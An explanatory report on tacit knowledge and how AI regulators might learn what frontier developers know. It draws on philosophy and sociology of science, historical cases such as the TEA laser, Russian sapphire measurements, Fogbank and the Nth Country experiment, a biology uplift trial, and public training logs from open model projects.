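# Tacit knowledge of frontier AI models and what regulators can learn from documents, testing and presence

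## What tacit knowledge is, and four ways knowledge can fail to reach a regulator

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people show in what they can do or judge but have not put, or cannot put, into words. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi made the idea famous in the mid-twentieth century, and philosophers, sociologists and economists have argued ever since about how much of it there is. The question matters to AI regulators because frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, know things about those models that appear in no published document. Regulators must find another way to get that knowledge or do without it.

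Four technical terms come up often. A training run is one continuous process of adjusting a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, using data or reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved at one point in its training. Elicitation is getting a model to show the most it can do, through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training. A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards.

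Suppose an engineer at such a company is watching a training run in its fifth week. The loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts its training data, is falling as it should. Automatic alarms will stop the run if the loss jumps past a set limit, and none has gone off. She stops the run anyway. The small spikes in the loss are taking longer to settle than they did last week, she says, and the whole thing looks wrong. Her team goes back to a checkpoint from two days earlier, searches the data that went in after it, and finds a faulty batch.

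A regulator could not share that judgment just by getting a copy of the curve, because an untrained eye sees a line going down. The alarm log is worse, since it gives false comfort. Asking the engineer helps a little. She can mention the slow spikes, though she may have no number for how slow is too slow. She has watched perhaps thirty runs and seen a dozen of them fail. The regulator would need some mix of the curve, the history of those earlier runs, practice in reading such curves, and some of the engineer's eye for trouble, and there is no reason to expect all of these to reach the regulator in the same way.

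### Polanyi, Ryle and Collins

Polanyi's own example of tacit knowledge was recognising a face. People can pick a familiar face out of a thousand, even a million, but usually cannot say how. Police used the Identikit, a set of drawn noses, mouths and hairlines from which a witness put together a likeness. As *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) retells the example, the kit works only because the witness can match each drawn feature against a remembered whole, which is what Polanyi meant by "we can know more than we can tell".

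The line is less pessimistic than people usually take it to be, because the face did reach the police. The witness could not describe it but could recognise it, and somebody had built a device that needed only recognition. A regulator could similarly show the engineer forty old loss curves, ask which runs she would have stopped, and compare her picks with what happened. That would give a partial picture of her judgment without requiring her to state a rule. If pressed for the rule, she may come up with one that is worse than her judgment, much as Polanyi's pianist falters when he attends to his fingers.

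In the 1940s, the philosopher Gilbert Ryle drew a related distinction between knowing that something is so and knowing how to do something. His best-known argument is a regress. Suppose that acting intelligently always required first considering a true proposition about how to act. Considering a proposition is itself something people do well or badly, so doing it intelligently would require first considering another proposition, and so on without end. Philosophers still dispute how best to reconstruct the argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* notes, though most have sided with Ryle in treating the two kinds of knowledge as largely independent. But Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued in 2001 that there is no fundamental distinction between them, according to Navarro's (2019) summary.

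This matters less to a regulator than one might think. If Stanley and Williamson are right, the engineer knows a fact, roughly that a failing run looks like *this*, but she knows it by way of a curve she can point to and still can't give the regulator a sentence that states it.

The sociologist Harry Collins is more useful, because he sorts tacit knowledge by the reason it has stayed unsaid. Collins (2010), in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, separates three kinds:

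- Relational tacit knowledge is what people could describe if someone put in the effort.
- Somatic tacit knowledge is what human bodies can do without their owners being able to say how, such as balancing on a bicycle.
- Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, as the rules of a language do, and individuals draw on it by living in that society.

In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to reviewers of the book, Collins says that relational knowledge is tacit for no deep reason. People keep it secret or don't realise that someone else needs to hear it. He puts much of what the builders of an early laser had to learn from one another in this category. He thinks science could in principle spell out somatic knowledge too, but he expects collective knowledge to resist this for the foreseeable future. His example is a master baker. A machine can take over much of the baker's work, but not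 the judgment of how far a loaf may stray from the ideal and still be acceptable. Many decisions that AI staff make rely on similar judgment. Whether a model's odd answer is a harmless quirk or a warning depends on standards that a community of researchers shares and keeps revising.

Collins adds that all three kinds feel the same to the person who lacks them, because they mostly turn up together and each is learned by spending time with someone who has it. So a regulator should be cautious when a company's staff say that "you have to work here to understand". They may be describing something deep, or something nobody has bothered to mention.

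### The economists' objection

In *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness* (2000), the economists Robin Cowan, Paul David and Dominique Foray suspected that much of what is called tacit is knowledge that nobody has yet had enough reason to write down. Writing knowledge down takes time and money, and people do it when the benefits justify it.

If they are right, a regulator can make it worthwhile for companies to write more down by requiring them to keep certain records. By the same reasoning, a company may prefer to leave something unwritten because a regulator or court could later demand the document. A duty to hand over only existing records may therefore lead companies to keep fewer of them.

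*"Sticky Information" and the Locus of Problem Solving* (von Hippel, 1994) defines the stickiness of a piece of information as the extra expenditure needed to transfer it to a given place in a form that a given seeker can use. This definition leaves open whether the information can, in principle, be put into words. Stickiness depends on the holder and the seeker as well as on the information. It increases if the holder charges for access or if the seeker lacks the background to understand the information. Tacit information is only one kind of sticky information.

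David Teece studied 26 international technology transfers and measured the cost of passing on the know-how that doesn't come with the machines and blueprints. It ranged from 2 to 59 percent of total project costs and averaged 19 percent. These were industrial projects in the 1970s, so we can't infer anything about AI from the average. But both sides in such projects wanted the transfer to succeed, which a regulator can't count on.

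Von Hippel's paper also explains how information that would take seconds to write down can be hard to get because nobody thinks to mention it. One example comes from a physicist whom Collins interviewed about copying a gravitational-wave detector. The physicist said that the critical thing might be how the original builder glued his sensors, and that the builder might forget to say that his technician always rests a copy of *Physical Review* on top of them for weight.

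The other is a study of 27 breakdowns in machines that assembled circuit boards. The engineers who diagnosed them worked partly in their laboratory and partly at the plant, two to three hours away by car. The work moved between the two sites about twice per problem, and seven times in at least one case. No single item of information was very hard to send to the laboratory, but nobody could tell which items the laboratory needed until someone had gone through the trial and error. This may be the strongest argument in the literature for sending people to where the knowledge is, and it holds even if all of that knowledge can be put into words.

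### Four kinds of knowledge, four remedies

None of these writers had regulators in mind, and none of their classifications quite suits a regulator. Collins's relational tacit knowledge includes both secrets and things nobody thought to mention, but a legal demand will obtain only the secrets. Stickiness covers all knowledge that is hard to transfer, whatever the reason. The four categories below are this report's own, though they draw on these earlier classifications, and they are sorted by what keeps the knowledge from reaching the regulator. The examples are four facts about the engineer's model, which her company has now finished and released.

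| Kind | A fact about the imagined model | What gets it to the regulator |
|---|---|---|
| **Withheld:** someone has written it down, and the company has not released it | A memo records that one checkpoint gave more help with a dangerous chemistry task than the released model does | A duty to disclose, or a right to inspect files |
| **Unrecorded:** someone could write it down, and nobody has | In week two the team left a large body of computer code out of the training data to save time; three people remember | A question to one of the three, or a duty to keep records |
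| **Skill-dependent:** it is on paper, and only a reader with the right experience can use it | The regulator holds full transcripts of a hacking test; a practised reader sees that the model failed because the testers had set up its tools badly, and anyone else sees a weak model | Experienced readers on the regulator's side |
| **Strictly tacit:** its holders cannot state it, and others gain it only by practice or long contact | Even after the team fixed the data, the run looked slightly off to the engineer in a way she cannot describe | Long work beside her, or hiring her |

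The remedies are poor substitutes for one another. A disclosure law does not help with the missing code, because there is no document to disclose. Demanding more documents makes the third case worse, because the regulator already has the transcripts and would have more of them to misread. Von Hippel cites a finding by Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal that a firm's capacity to learn from outside information depends largely on what it already knows, and there is no obvious reason why a public agency would be different. Placing an assessor inside the company for six months would be a waste if the regulator only needed a memo it could have obtained with a formal letter.

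The table oversimplifies the fourth case. The regulator cannot easily acquire the engineer's skill at spotting a bad run, but she can tell it in one sentence that she is uneasy about one. If the regulator cannot check her reasoning, the value of her judgment depends on how many runs she has called bad and how many of those turned out to be bad. A company could keep that record with little effort.

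The boundaries between these categories are not sharp. Unrecorded knowledge becomes withheld knowledge when someone writes a memo and files it. Skill-dependent knowledge shades into the strictly tacit, since people learn to read transcripts well by practice. A rough test for doubtful cases is whether an experienced engineer from a rival developer could work the thing out with full access to the company's files. If she could, the knowledge is withheld when the regulator lacks those files and skill-dependent when it has them. If she would have to ask somebody, it is unrecorded, and if she would have to work with the team for months, it is strictly tacit. Given Collins's warning that everything feels deep from outside, it also seems sensible to treat a claim that knowledge is tacit as unproven until somebody has asked good questions and failed to get an answer.

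### Judging a model without being able to build one

A regulator has to judge a model and the evidence a company offers about it, but it does not need to be able to train one. So it does not need to know what the engineer knows in the way that she knows it, which would be close to impossible.

In *Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), Collins and his colleague Robert Evans separated contributory expertise, the ability to do the work of a field, from interactional expertise. In its developed sense, interactional expertise is the ability to discuss and judge that work without being able to do it, gained through long contact with practitioners. Their later paper, *Expertise Revisited I* (2015), makes the bolder claim that immersion in a field's talk can give a person an understanding as good as the practitioners' own for making technical judgments. Nobody learns to do the work that way, but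 they argue that peer review and grant assessment would be impossible without this kind of understanding, because reviewers mostly do not do the work they are reviewing.

Collins spent years among gravitational-wave physicists, long enough to pass later for one of them in a blind test of written answers. In 2000 he argued with Barry Barish, the director of the LIGO project, which was building detectors four kilometres long. Barish held that a 40-metre prototype had already reduced the noise to the level required, and that the extra length would do the rest. Collins asked whether the prototype had used "power recycling", an arrangement that the big detectors would need. It had not. Barish readily agreed that some noise could depend on the arrangement, but he considered that tedious engineering and no threat to the design. Collins didn't win the argument, but he identified a condition that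 the large detectors would face and the prototype hadn't tested. A regulator faced with safety tests on a smaller or earlier model needs to be able to ask that kind of question.

Interactional expertise has limits, most of which Collins and Evans acknowledge. Collins's objection drew on the case of a disaffected LIGO scientist, so the outsider's good question depended partly on an insider who disagreed. The expertise is also slow to acquire. Collins spent nearly a decade on it before the blind test, and he and Evans suspect that it fades without regular contact with people who do the work. Reading is a poor substitute for that contact. They wrote in 2002 that the people most certain about a scientific dispute are usually those one step outside it, because they learn of it from digests that leave out the doubts. A system card is a digest, and an official who knows a model only through its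 system card could easily become more certain about it than the staff who wrote the card.

Collins, Evans and Weinel (2016), in *Expertise revisited II*, also hold that in many circumstances a purely interactional expert, who has learned a field only by talking with its practitioners, should not wield the power that goes with a professional scientist's responsibility. They have in mind committees that settle the future of a science. Their objection applies less to a regulator, whose authority comes from law, but it still counts against an official who overrules engineers on a technical point on the basis of conversation alone. The 2002 paper suggests a middle course in its account of people who manage large physics projects. These managers cannot do most of the work they oversee, but they manage better if they have worked in a related science and know from experience what such work involves.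 For an AI regulator, that would mean having some staff who have trained smaller or older models themselves and have seen at least one training run go wrong.

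## What laboratories in other sciences show about learning from documents

A few researchers have tested how much of a skill can be learned from documents. Most of their cases come from physics, where it is usually clear whether a copy works. The learners in these studies wanted to do the work themselves, which is more than a regulator needs, so the studies probably overstate how much tacit knowledge a regulator would have to acquire. They are more useful for understanding why written accounts fail.

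### The laser that nobody built from the journals

In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure, when no other group had got above about half that. A laser needs a discharge spread evenly through the gas, but at high pressure electricity tends to jump through it as an arc. The Canadians used pulses too short for an arc to form and fired them across the tube instead of along it. The device became known as the TEA ("transversely excited atmospheric") laser. It was small and cheap, and anyone who had built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

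In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) traced how laboratories learned to build a TEA laser. In the summer of 1971 he found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and he later interviewed the five North American laboratories from which the technique had reached Britain. To check that he had missed nobody, he sent a questionnaire to every physics department in Britain and searched grant applications and citations, but found no new names.

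Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. Those sources included preprints and internal reports, and by then about thirteen papers a quarter were citing the first article. The laboratories that succeeded had learned from another laboratory with a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or staff moves. In four of the twelve links he mapped, someone went to work at the other laboratory for a time. Two interviewees described trying to learn from a person who had all the details but had never built the laser, and both attempts failed. That should worry regulators, because a company may well send its policy staff to answer their technical questions.

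Secrecy was part of the trouble. One member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that scientists publish enough to prove they have done something but never enough to let anyone else do it. Visitors learned more, but some hosts only answered questions, so visitors missed whatever they didn't know to ask about. One scientist said he had always told "nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". Scientists admitted to this tactic only when Collins pressed them with detailed technical questions. Collins also saw apparatus that one laboratory had kept from a visiting scientist, presumably because Collins was not a competitor. Regulators are not competitors either, but companies have other reasons to be careful with them.

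But the builders themselves often didn't know what mattered. Physics Today's *Q&A* with Collins gives an example. Someone working from the circuit diagram would naturally put the big, heavy capacitor on the bench. The lead from there to the top electrode would be too long, and its inductance (roughly, how strongly it opposes rapid changes in current) would stop the laser from working. Anyone who had visited a working laser would have built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

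Written instructions could also demand more precision than necessary. One laboratory received equations for the shape of its electrodes, along with the impression that it had to machine them very precisely, which it found impossible. Meanwhile another British laboratory had succeeded with electrodes filed roughly to shape from templates, and an American one with lengths of aluminium banister rail. Collins thought the first laboratory had lost perhaps six months and £2,000, which a conversation between the British laboratories would have saved.

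Collins's study covers one device and a dozen laboratories, and he admits that he chose a case likely to illustrate his thesis, because the work was experimental and the field was so new that few people had picked up its habits as students. He does not claim that building a TEA laser from print was impossible. Two laboratories, one British and one French, were at most six months behind the Canadians with a more advanced version of their own. Later, an American university laboratory set out to build a laser from an unusually detailed article that included scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. It first phoned the authors to ask whether the tolerances were correct, and after the call it changed the electrode material. Collins published before the outcome of that attempt was known.

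### Why physicists doubted a Russian measurement

Everyone agreed that the TEA laser worked, but other laboratories could not repeat a measurement of sapphire that a group at Moscow State University, led by Vladimir Braginsky, had reported for about twenty years. The group had measured sapphire's quality factor, or Q, which describes how slowly a material's vibrations die away. A bell that rings for a long time has a high Q. The Russians reported values of up to 400 million at room temperature. Physicists who wanted to detect gravitational waves needed mirrors made of a material with a very high Q. Groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow tried to match the Russian figure, but none came near it until the summer of 1999.

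Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, explains why Western physicists hesitated either to believe the result or to dismiss it. One reason to believe it was that mistakes in this experiment nearly always make the reading too low, since a crystal can lose energy in many ways but can hardly ever gain any by accident. But the Russian crystals might have been special ones developed for the military, and the Russians did nothing to clear this up. The Cold War had also left Western scientists with few contacts in Russia and little idea of how to rank its research groups. One of the group's earlier results, on another subject, had led to a public dispute with a famous American experimentalist that was never fully settled.

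In the summer of 1998 members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow, and soon afterwards a Russian whom Collins calls Checkhov spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high reading, but the Glasgow physicists were now sure that the Russian results were right. Checkhov left them a piece of sapphire. They spent three weeks trying twenty ways of suspending it, but their readings were far below the value he had led them to expect. When they emailed him, he checked the Moscow notebooks and replied that the piece was not as good as he had said, and they still believed him. He came back the next summer with another piece, and after about ninety hours of work in one week they measured a Q of over 100 million. A member of the Glasgow team later repeated the result at Stanford with no Russian present.

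The Glasgow group had some basis for trusting Checkhov, because he kept correctly predicting which changes would improve the reading and which would spoil it. But the head of the group also told Collins that after a week of working with someone "you either trust them or you don't", which is much weaker evidence. An assessor who works for months among a company's staff will probably come to trust them in the same way, whether or not they are right about their model. Counting how many of the staff's predictions come true would be a better guide, as with the engineer's verdicts on training runs.

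To measure Q, the experimenter hangs the crystal in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, sets it ringing, and times how fast the ringing fades. The skill lies in losing as little energy as possible through the thread. A book the Russians had published in 1985 already contained some of what Glasgow lacked. It included a diagram with a very short thread and the advice to put a film of fat, such as pork fat, where the thread touches the crystal. But readers could easily take the diagram as schematic, and no written instruction could specify the right amount of fat. Glasgow had been using steel piano wire, another kind of grease, and suspensions about as long as those planned for the full-size detectors.

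Checkhov used fine Chinese silk thread, which he sometimes greased by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The Glasgow group adopted the technique and found that only some people had suitable skin, so its notebooks came to include entries such as "Fred-greased Russian thread". After a morning of identical readings, the Glasgow group would have been tempted to accept the number, but Checkhov would continue for days, making tiny changes, before he believed it. He also pumped the air out for only half as long as they did so that he could fit in more attempts, and saved the best vacuum for the final measurement.

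In the four-way sort, most of this knowledge was unrecorded or skill-dependent. Collins doubts that any of the deepest kind, which people acquire only by growing into a community, passed between Moscow and Glasgow, since the two groups already shared the same broad scientific language. Before the visits, neither side knew which details the other needed. Once people knew what to look for, they could put much of the knowledge that did pass into words, as Collins does in his paper. Visits were not the only way to replicate the Russian results, though. In July 1999 an Australian group briefly mentioned that it had done so independently, using a tungsten wire.

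Collins suggests that scientists could improve their papers simply by reporting how hard a result was to get. In his invented example, scientists admit in their paper that their first success took 17 months and around 165 runs, and that a new sample now takes about seven runs. A reader would then know how long to keep trying before doubting the claim. A similar figure in a system card would show readers how many attempts the testers made before concluding that a model could not do something. Collins concedes that under present conventions such an admission would look like weakness, and a company selling a model has more reason than a physicist to avoid looking weak.

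### Nuclear weapons

Weapons design is the field in which governments have worried most about what people can learn from documents. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) drew on the history of weapons programmes and the recollections of designers. They argued that if design work stopped and the old designers had no successors to teach, nuclear weapons would be uninvented in an important though qualified sense, and a country that started again would be closer to reinventing them than to copying them.

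According to an article in The Independent, the physicists of the Manhattan Project expected the hard part to be producing plutonium or enriched uranium, and thought the bomb itself would then be simple to make. Eugene Wigner even advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because the work there would be too easy. The laboratory eventually had several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering tasks that the physicists had underestimated. Some of this evidence comes from weapons designers, who had an interest in being thought irreplaceable, so it should be discounted somewhat.

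The evidence from Fogbank does not depend on anyone's opinion of their own skill. Fogbank is the code name of a secret material in the W76, a warhead for American submarine-launched missiles. The United States stopped making it around the end of the 1980s and later needed more to refurbish the warheads. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that the responsible agency had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left. Engineers built a new plant and followed the old process as best they could, but the product was not right. According to an account that Los Alamos published the same year, a cleaning step in the modern process removed an impurity from one of the ingredients, and the finished material needed that impurity.

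The original workers had not known this, so they could not have written it down or told anyone who asked. If they had still been working there, they might have gone on making good Fogbank out of habit, without knowing why it was good. Better record-keeping therefore has a limit, because people record what they think matters. To recover the process, the engineers had to make the material and study it to work out what the old process had really been doing.

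### The Nth Country experiment

The best-known evidence on the other side comes from Livermore, an American weapons laboratory. In 1964 it asked recent physics PhDs with no background in nuclear weapons to design a nuclear weapon from open literature. The aim was to learn what another country, the "Nth", could do without access to secrets. Two men began, a third joined in 1965, and one of the first two left in 1966. The National Security Archive (2025), which published the declassified papers, puts the effort at three man-years. The supervising committee communicated with the physicists only in writing, because its members feared that a raised eyebrow might give something away.

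The team chose a plutonium implosion bomb over a simpler uranium design, partly because the problem was more interesting, and finished in December 1966. A State Department notice called the result a "workable" weapons design. Decades later David Dobson, one of the physicists, recalled that James Frank, a senior Livermore designer, had told him the bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as Hiroshima.

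The bomb design from the Nth Country Experiment may not have worked. Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, went through the censored report and found no evidence that it would have. Two Livermore reviewers ran their own calculations, using computer codes the team didn't have, and got different results from the team's. In the surviving fragments of their critique, they also call confidence in the expected yield unwarranted. Wellerstein argues that weapons designers trust their own designs because they have thousands of test explosions behind them. The papers released in 2025 weaken his case a little. When Frank introduced the team's briefings, he listed the experiment's success as one of two unclassified facts about it, but what he meant by success is still redacted.

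Besides library documents, the team had the use of Livermore's computers and answers from people who knew the subject. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) reports that when the physicists wanted to run a test, they described it in writing and sent it through an intermediary to anonymous bomb designers, who calculated the result and sent it back. The team also knew from the start that a bomb was possible, which the wartime scientists had not known.

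Asked whether any three physicists could have done the same, Frank suggested not, because these three were in the top quartile of American physics PhDs. He also told audiences that passing on knowledge and understanding was much harder than passing on a few secret pages. The experiment is good evidence that able people with time and feedback can get a long way using open literature. It involved no manufacture, so it doesn't show whether documents are enough to build a bomb.

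### Novices in a biology laboratory

All of those learners were trained scientists. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with almost no laboratory experience. They had eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory to work on tasks that together model reverse genetics, the making of a virus from its known genetic sequence. They got goals and safety training but no protocols and no teacher. Half could use the internet with AI tools blocked. The other half could also use the leading large language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off.

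The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks of cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), against five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent), a difference that could easily be chance. The trial was too small for success rates this low. Hong and colleagues had planned for rates of 40.4 percent with AI and 18.8 percent without, and at the rates they saw, they had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. An analysis they added afterwards, pooling all the tasks, estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further through the procedures at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

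The results from the group without AI are at least as informative about documents. In that group, 55.3 percent kept human cells alive and growing through three rounds of transfer, with nobody there to show them how. The researchers had expected cell culture to be hard because people usually learn sterile technique and the look of healthy cells from a mentor. But both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, and videos let learners watch someone's hands. Written sources plus video demonstrations were apparently enough for many people, at least for this task.

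In cloning, by contrast, the models often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants with AI first requested materials sooner, but they asked for the correct ones at about the same rate as everyone else. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may lack the knowledge to recognise a wrong answer or to think of the next question.

The trial has no group that learned from a practised person, so it can't measure what personal contact would have added. It used models from mid-2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Opus 4, and models have improved a great deal since. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, was one of the funders and had a seat on the advisory board that authorised publication, although the funders had no authority over the trial's design. As of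 October 2026 there appears to be no similar trial with newer models.

### When documents were enough, and how far AI work is like a workbench

Documents were most useful when readers already knew the trade and could find out quickly, without relying on someone's judgment, whether an attempt had worked. The Livermore physicists had computers and calculated test results, and the novices could count their living cells and try again as often as they liked. It also helped to know that the thing could be done. A physicist told Collins that nobody would have the patience to line up a helium–neon laser without already knowing that one could work. Documents failed when their writers didn't know which details mattered, as with the TEA laser's capacitor and the Fogbank impurity, or when readers couldn't tell good instructions from bad ones.

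AI work differs from all these cases because a model can be copied as a file, which should help a regulator a lot. One British group built what they thought was an exact copy of a working laser, but it didn't work, and they gave up without learning why. A copy of a checkpoint, run with the same code and settings, is for practical purposes the same model, including whatever its makers failed to notice. If Fogbank had been a file, the impurity would have been copied too. So a regulator that receives the model itself gets a good deal of knowledge that nobody had to write down.

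Computers also automatically record much of what happens on them, and some developers have published the logs of their training runs. But a log contains only what somebody set it to capture. It may show that a team restarted a run but omit the earlier conversation that explains why.

Judgment is harder to copy, even when the work is entirely digital. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how well written criteria and automatic checks could predict people's choices, such as which code changes a software project accepts. They compared the results with the predictions of a model trained directly on the texts and the choices. In software engineering, the written criteria fell short of the trained model by 8 to 28 percent, depending on the task. Spangher and colleagues say they have ruled out several other explanations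 for the gap, but they don't claim that it is tacit knowledge.

A regulator that tried to learn the engineer's judgment this way, from her verdicts on old loss curves, would have too few examples. The researchers had 225,000 accepted and rejected code changes, whereas a company may have stopped only a few dozen training runs.

Testing a model is more like measuring sapphire than building a laser, which either works or doesn't. Poor elicitation gives a low reading, as a badly hung crystal does, and false high readings are less common. An outside tester who finds a dangerous capability usually needs no further evidence, but a failure to find one means little until somebody knows how hard the tester tried. Glasgow kept trying for so long because Moscow had published a high number. A regulator whose test gives a low result will often have only the company's figure to compare it with, and if that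 is low too, the regulator has no obvious reason to keep trying.

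## What developers learn from training runs and failed experiments

Nobody can tell from a finished model's parameters what its developers tried first, why they restarted training in the second week, or which of their fixes did nothing. Frontier developers publish little of this history, so the best evidence comes from teams that trained smaller or older models in the open.

In 2022 Meta released OPT-175B, a language model roughly the size of GPT-3. According to Meta's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B*, the release included all the team's notes and its full daily logbook. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) is a book-length account of how it trained SmolLM3, a small model with 3 billion parameters. Marin, a project that trains language models in public, has published a retrospective on a 32-billion-parameter model with dimensions copied from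 OLMo 2, another fully open model. None of these is a frontier model, and teams that publish their mistakes are probably not typical, but the stages of the work are broadly the same at any scale.

The last column below describes what a company that doesn't work in the open would probably lose or keep to itself.

| Stage | What computers log | What people decide | What tends to disappear |
|---|---|---|---|
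| Small-scale trials | Settings, loss curve and test scores of each trial | Which ideas deserve a trial, and when to believe the result | Failed trials, and ideas the team dropped in conversation |
| Choice of settings | The final configuration | How much risk of instability to accept for a better score | The runner-up settings and the case for them |
| Launch | Speed, errors, state of the hardware | Whether to repair a fault or work around it | False starts |
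| Loss spikes and hardware faults | Every spike and every failed chip | Whether a spike matters, and how far back to go | Stretches of training that the team rolled back |
| Reinforcement learning | Rewards and the model's answers | Whether a rising reward means real skill | Most of the answers, unread, and earlier reward schemes |
| Stopping | Scores of the last checkpoints | Whether more training is worth the money | Abandoned endings |

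### Trials and settings

A large training run is too expensive to repeat, so teams first run ablations, which are short, cheap runs that each change one thing. Hugging Face ran more than 100 of them for SmolLM3. The ablations and debugging took 161,280 GPU-hours (hours of work by one specialised chip), compared with 276,480 for the main run.

Hugging Face's team needed so many trial models because intuition about language models is often wrong. Training on many scientific papers, for example, can make small models worse, even though it sounds sensible. An earlier paper had recommended that a quarter of the training text be computer code. When Hugging Face tried this, its trial models got much worse at English, so the team cut the share to a tenth.

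Deciding what a trial shows takes judgment. Hugging Face's rule is that a change that hurts a small trial will hurt the big run too, while a change that helps must be shown to work on a "reasonable number of tokens" (the word fragments that models read) before developers rely on it. Only experienced readers will have a rough idea how many tokens that is.

Choosing training settings takes the same kind of judgment. The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the parameters. In trials of 100 billion tokens, a rate of 0.0003 did slightly better than 0.0002, but the main run would be about a hundred times longer, and the team chose the lower rate because it feared instability. The published configuration lists the rate but not the reason for choosing it.

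Some conclusions in the record may also be wrong. In trials with a 1-billion-parameter model, two newer optimizers, the algorithms that update the parameters, beat the standard one. At 3 billion parameters they became unstable more often, so the Hugging Face team went back to the standard optimizer. The team later found a bug in the code that split the larger model across chips. The bug may have caused the instability, but the team had not confirmed this when it published, so it is unclear whether the optimizers themselves fail at that size.

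Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports* gives a one-line verdict on each trial. For z-loss, a small penalty that keeps a model's raw output scores from growing too large, the verdict was "z-loss seems not harmful. We'll use it." The verdict lists no benefit, but the retrospective reports that an earlier model had become unstable late in training and that a small z-loss had stopped the growth in its final layer.

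### Launch, and a fault that the logs missed

SmolLM3's training slowed sharply within hours of starting. Monitoring data led the team to suspect the data storage, but the slowdowns continued after they moved the data. The engineers then reproduced the slowdowns on a single machine, which ruled out faulty hardware, and traced them to data-loading code that built an index whose size grew with the planned length of the run. Earlier trials had been too short to expose the problem.

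A team swapped in an older data loader, and the loss curve became noisier. This reminded the team of a bug it had chased a few years before, in which the code shuffled documents but not the passages within them. The older loader had a similar flaw. The team was short of time, so it reshuffled the data by hand in about an hour and did not fix the loader.

A regulator could safely ignore all of that, but perhaps not the next fault. The relaunched run appeared to go smoothly for two days, with the loss falling, benchmark scores rising and no sign of a problem in the logs. After about 1 trillion of the planned 11 trillion tokens, the team compared the model with checkpoints of its predecessor at the same stage and found that the new model was worse, although it was nearly twice the size. This was because the two chips sharing the model had used the same random numbers to set their starting parameters.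 Hugging Face fixed the code and restarted the run from the beginning.

The run would have looked healthy to somebody who had only the logs. The team knew something was wrong because it had kept the old checkpoints and had a sense of how good the new model should be by then. It also found the cause within a day, because it had already tested nearly everything else that differed between the two models.

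Hardware problems repeatedly interrupted Meta's training of OPT-175B on 992 GPUs in 2021. Over two months, engineers restarted the run by hand at least 35 times, and it restarted automatically an estimated 70 or more times. The engineers on call kept a 114-page logbook, and disclosing a record that long helps only if someone has time to read it. *OPT-175B*, a short technical note on the run, gives two figures for its length, 63 calendar days and, according to Susan Zhang, who worked on it, 56 days. The note was written without searching the logbook for the missing week. Depending on the figure, the run was making progress for between 52 and 59 percent of the time.

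Developers have since automated much of this work. During 54 days of training its largest Llama 3 model on 16,000 GPUs, Meta counted 419 failures, about one every three hours, and automatic systems recovered from 99 percent of them. Cowan, David and Foray would expect this, since such frequent failures give a company good reason to turn a skill into a program.

### A decision about loss spikes

Marin's 32-billion-parameter run had many more loss spikes than its 8-billion-parameter run. The project worked in public, and many outsiders commented, some saying the run was doomed, some hedging, and others thinking the spikes looked acceptable. The team let the run continue because they thought spikes were fine as long as the model "recovered quickly" and the spikes "didn't really change the trajectory".

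Few developers publish anything so frank, but a reader still can't apply it to another run, because they can't tell from it how quick "quickly" is. The imagined engineer could judge this in her own run only because she had watched others. The record also omits who thought the run was doomed, what they had seen in their own runs, and why their view had less influence. A separate report by Marin adds that the team was also confident because the model was far ahead of Marin's earlier models for the same amount of computation, though the run still failed.

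At about step 56,400, the Marin team tightened a limit on the size of the gradient, which indicates which way to move the parameters. At about step 72,200 it began to cap unusually large updates, and then accidentally switched the cap off for several thousand steps. It also added a rule for skipping suspicious updates altogether, on a tip from Luca Soldaini, who works on OLMo. OLMo's code was already public, but Marin learned from him which few lines were worth copying.

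By step 80,000 the spikes were unmanageable. The team rebuilt the optimizer's internal state, which helped for a few thousand steps, and then tried Muon, a newer optimizer that Hugging Face had also tested. Muon failed too. The team discarded both attempts, and the retrospective leaves them out of its training total. The spikes disappeared after the team adopted QK-norm, which changes the part of the model that relates words to one another so that certain internal values don't grow too large.

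Marin had considered QK-norm at the start. Reports from the OLMo team, Google DeepMind and others suggested that it protected large models against spikes, but the Marin team left it out because its 8-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter trial had been stable without it. The team now calls that decision "hubris". Its hands-on experience had misled it, even though the right advice was already published. When company staff appeal to experience, a regulator might ask how large the models they worked on were.

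It is still unclear whether QK-norm was necessary. Marin notes that Meta seems to have trained much larger Llama 3 models without it, perhaps because Meta found a better way to tune the other settings. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes three models, the largest with 400 billion parameters, that finished training with no loss spikes. Its team used Muon, the optimizer that had failed at Marin.

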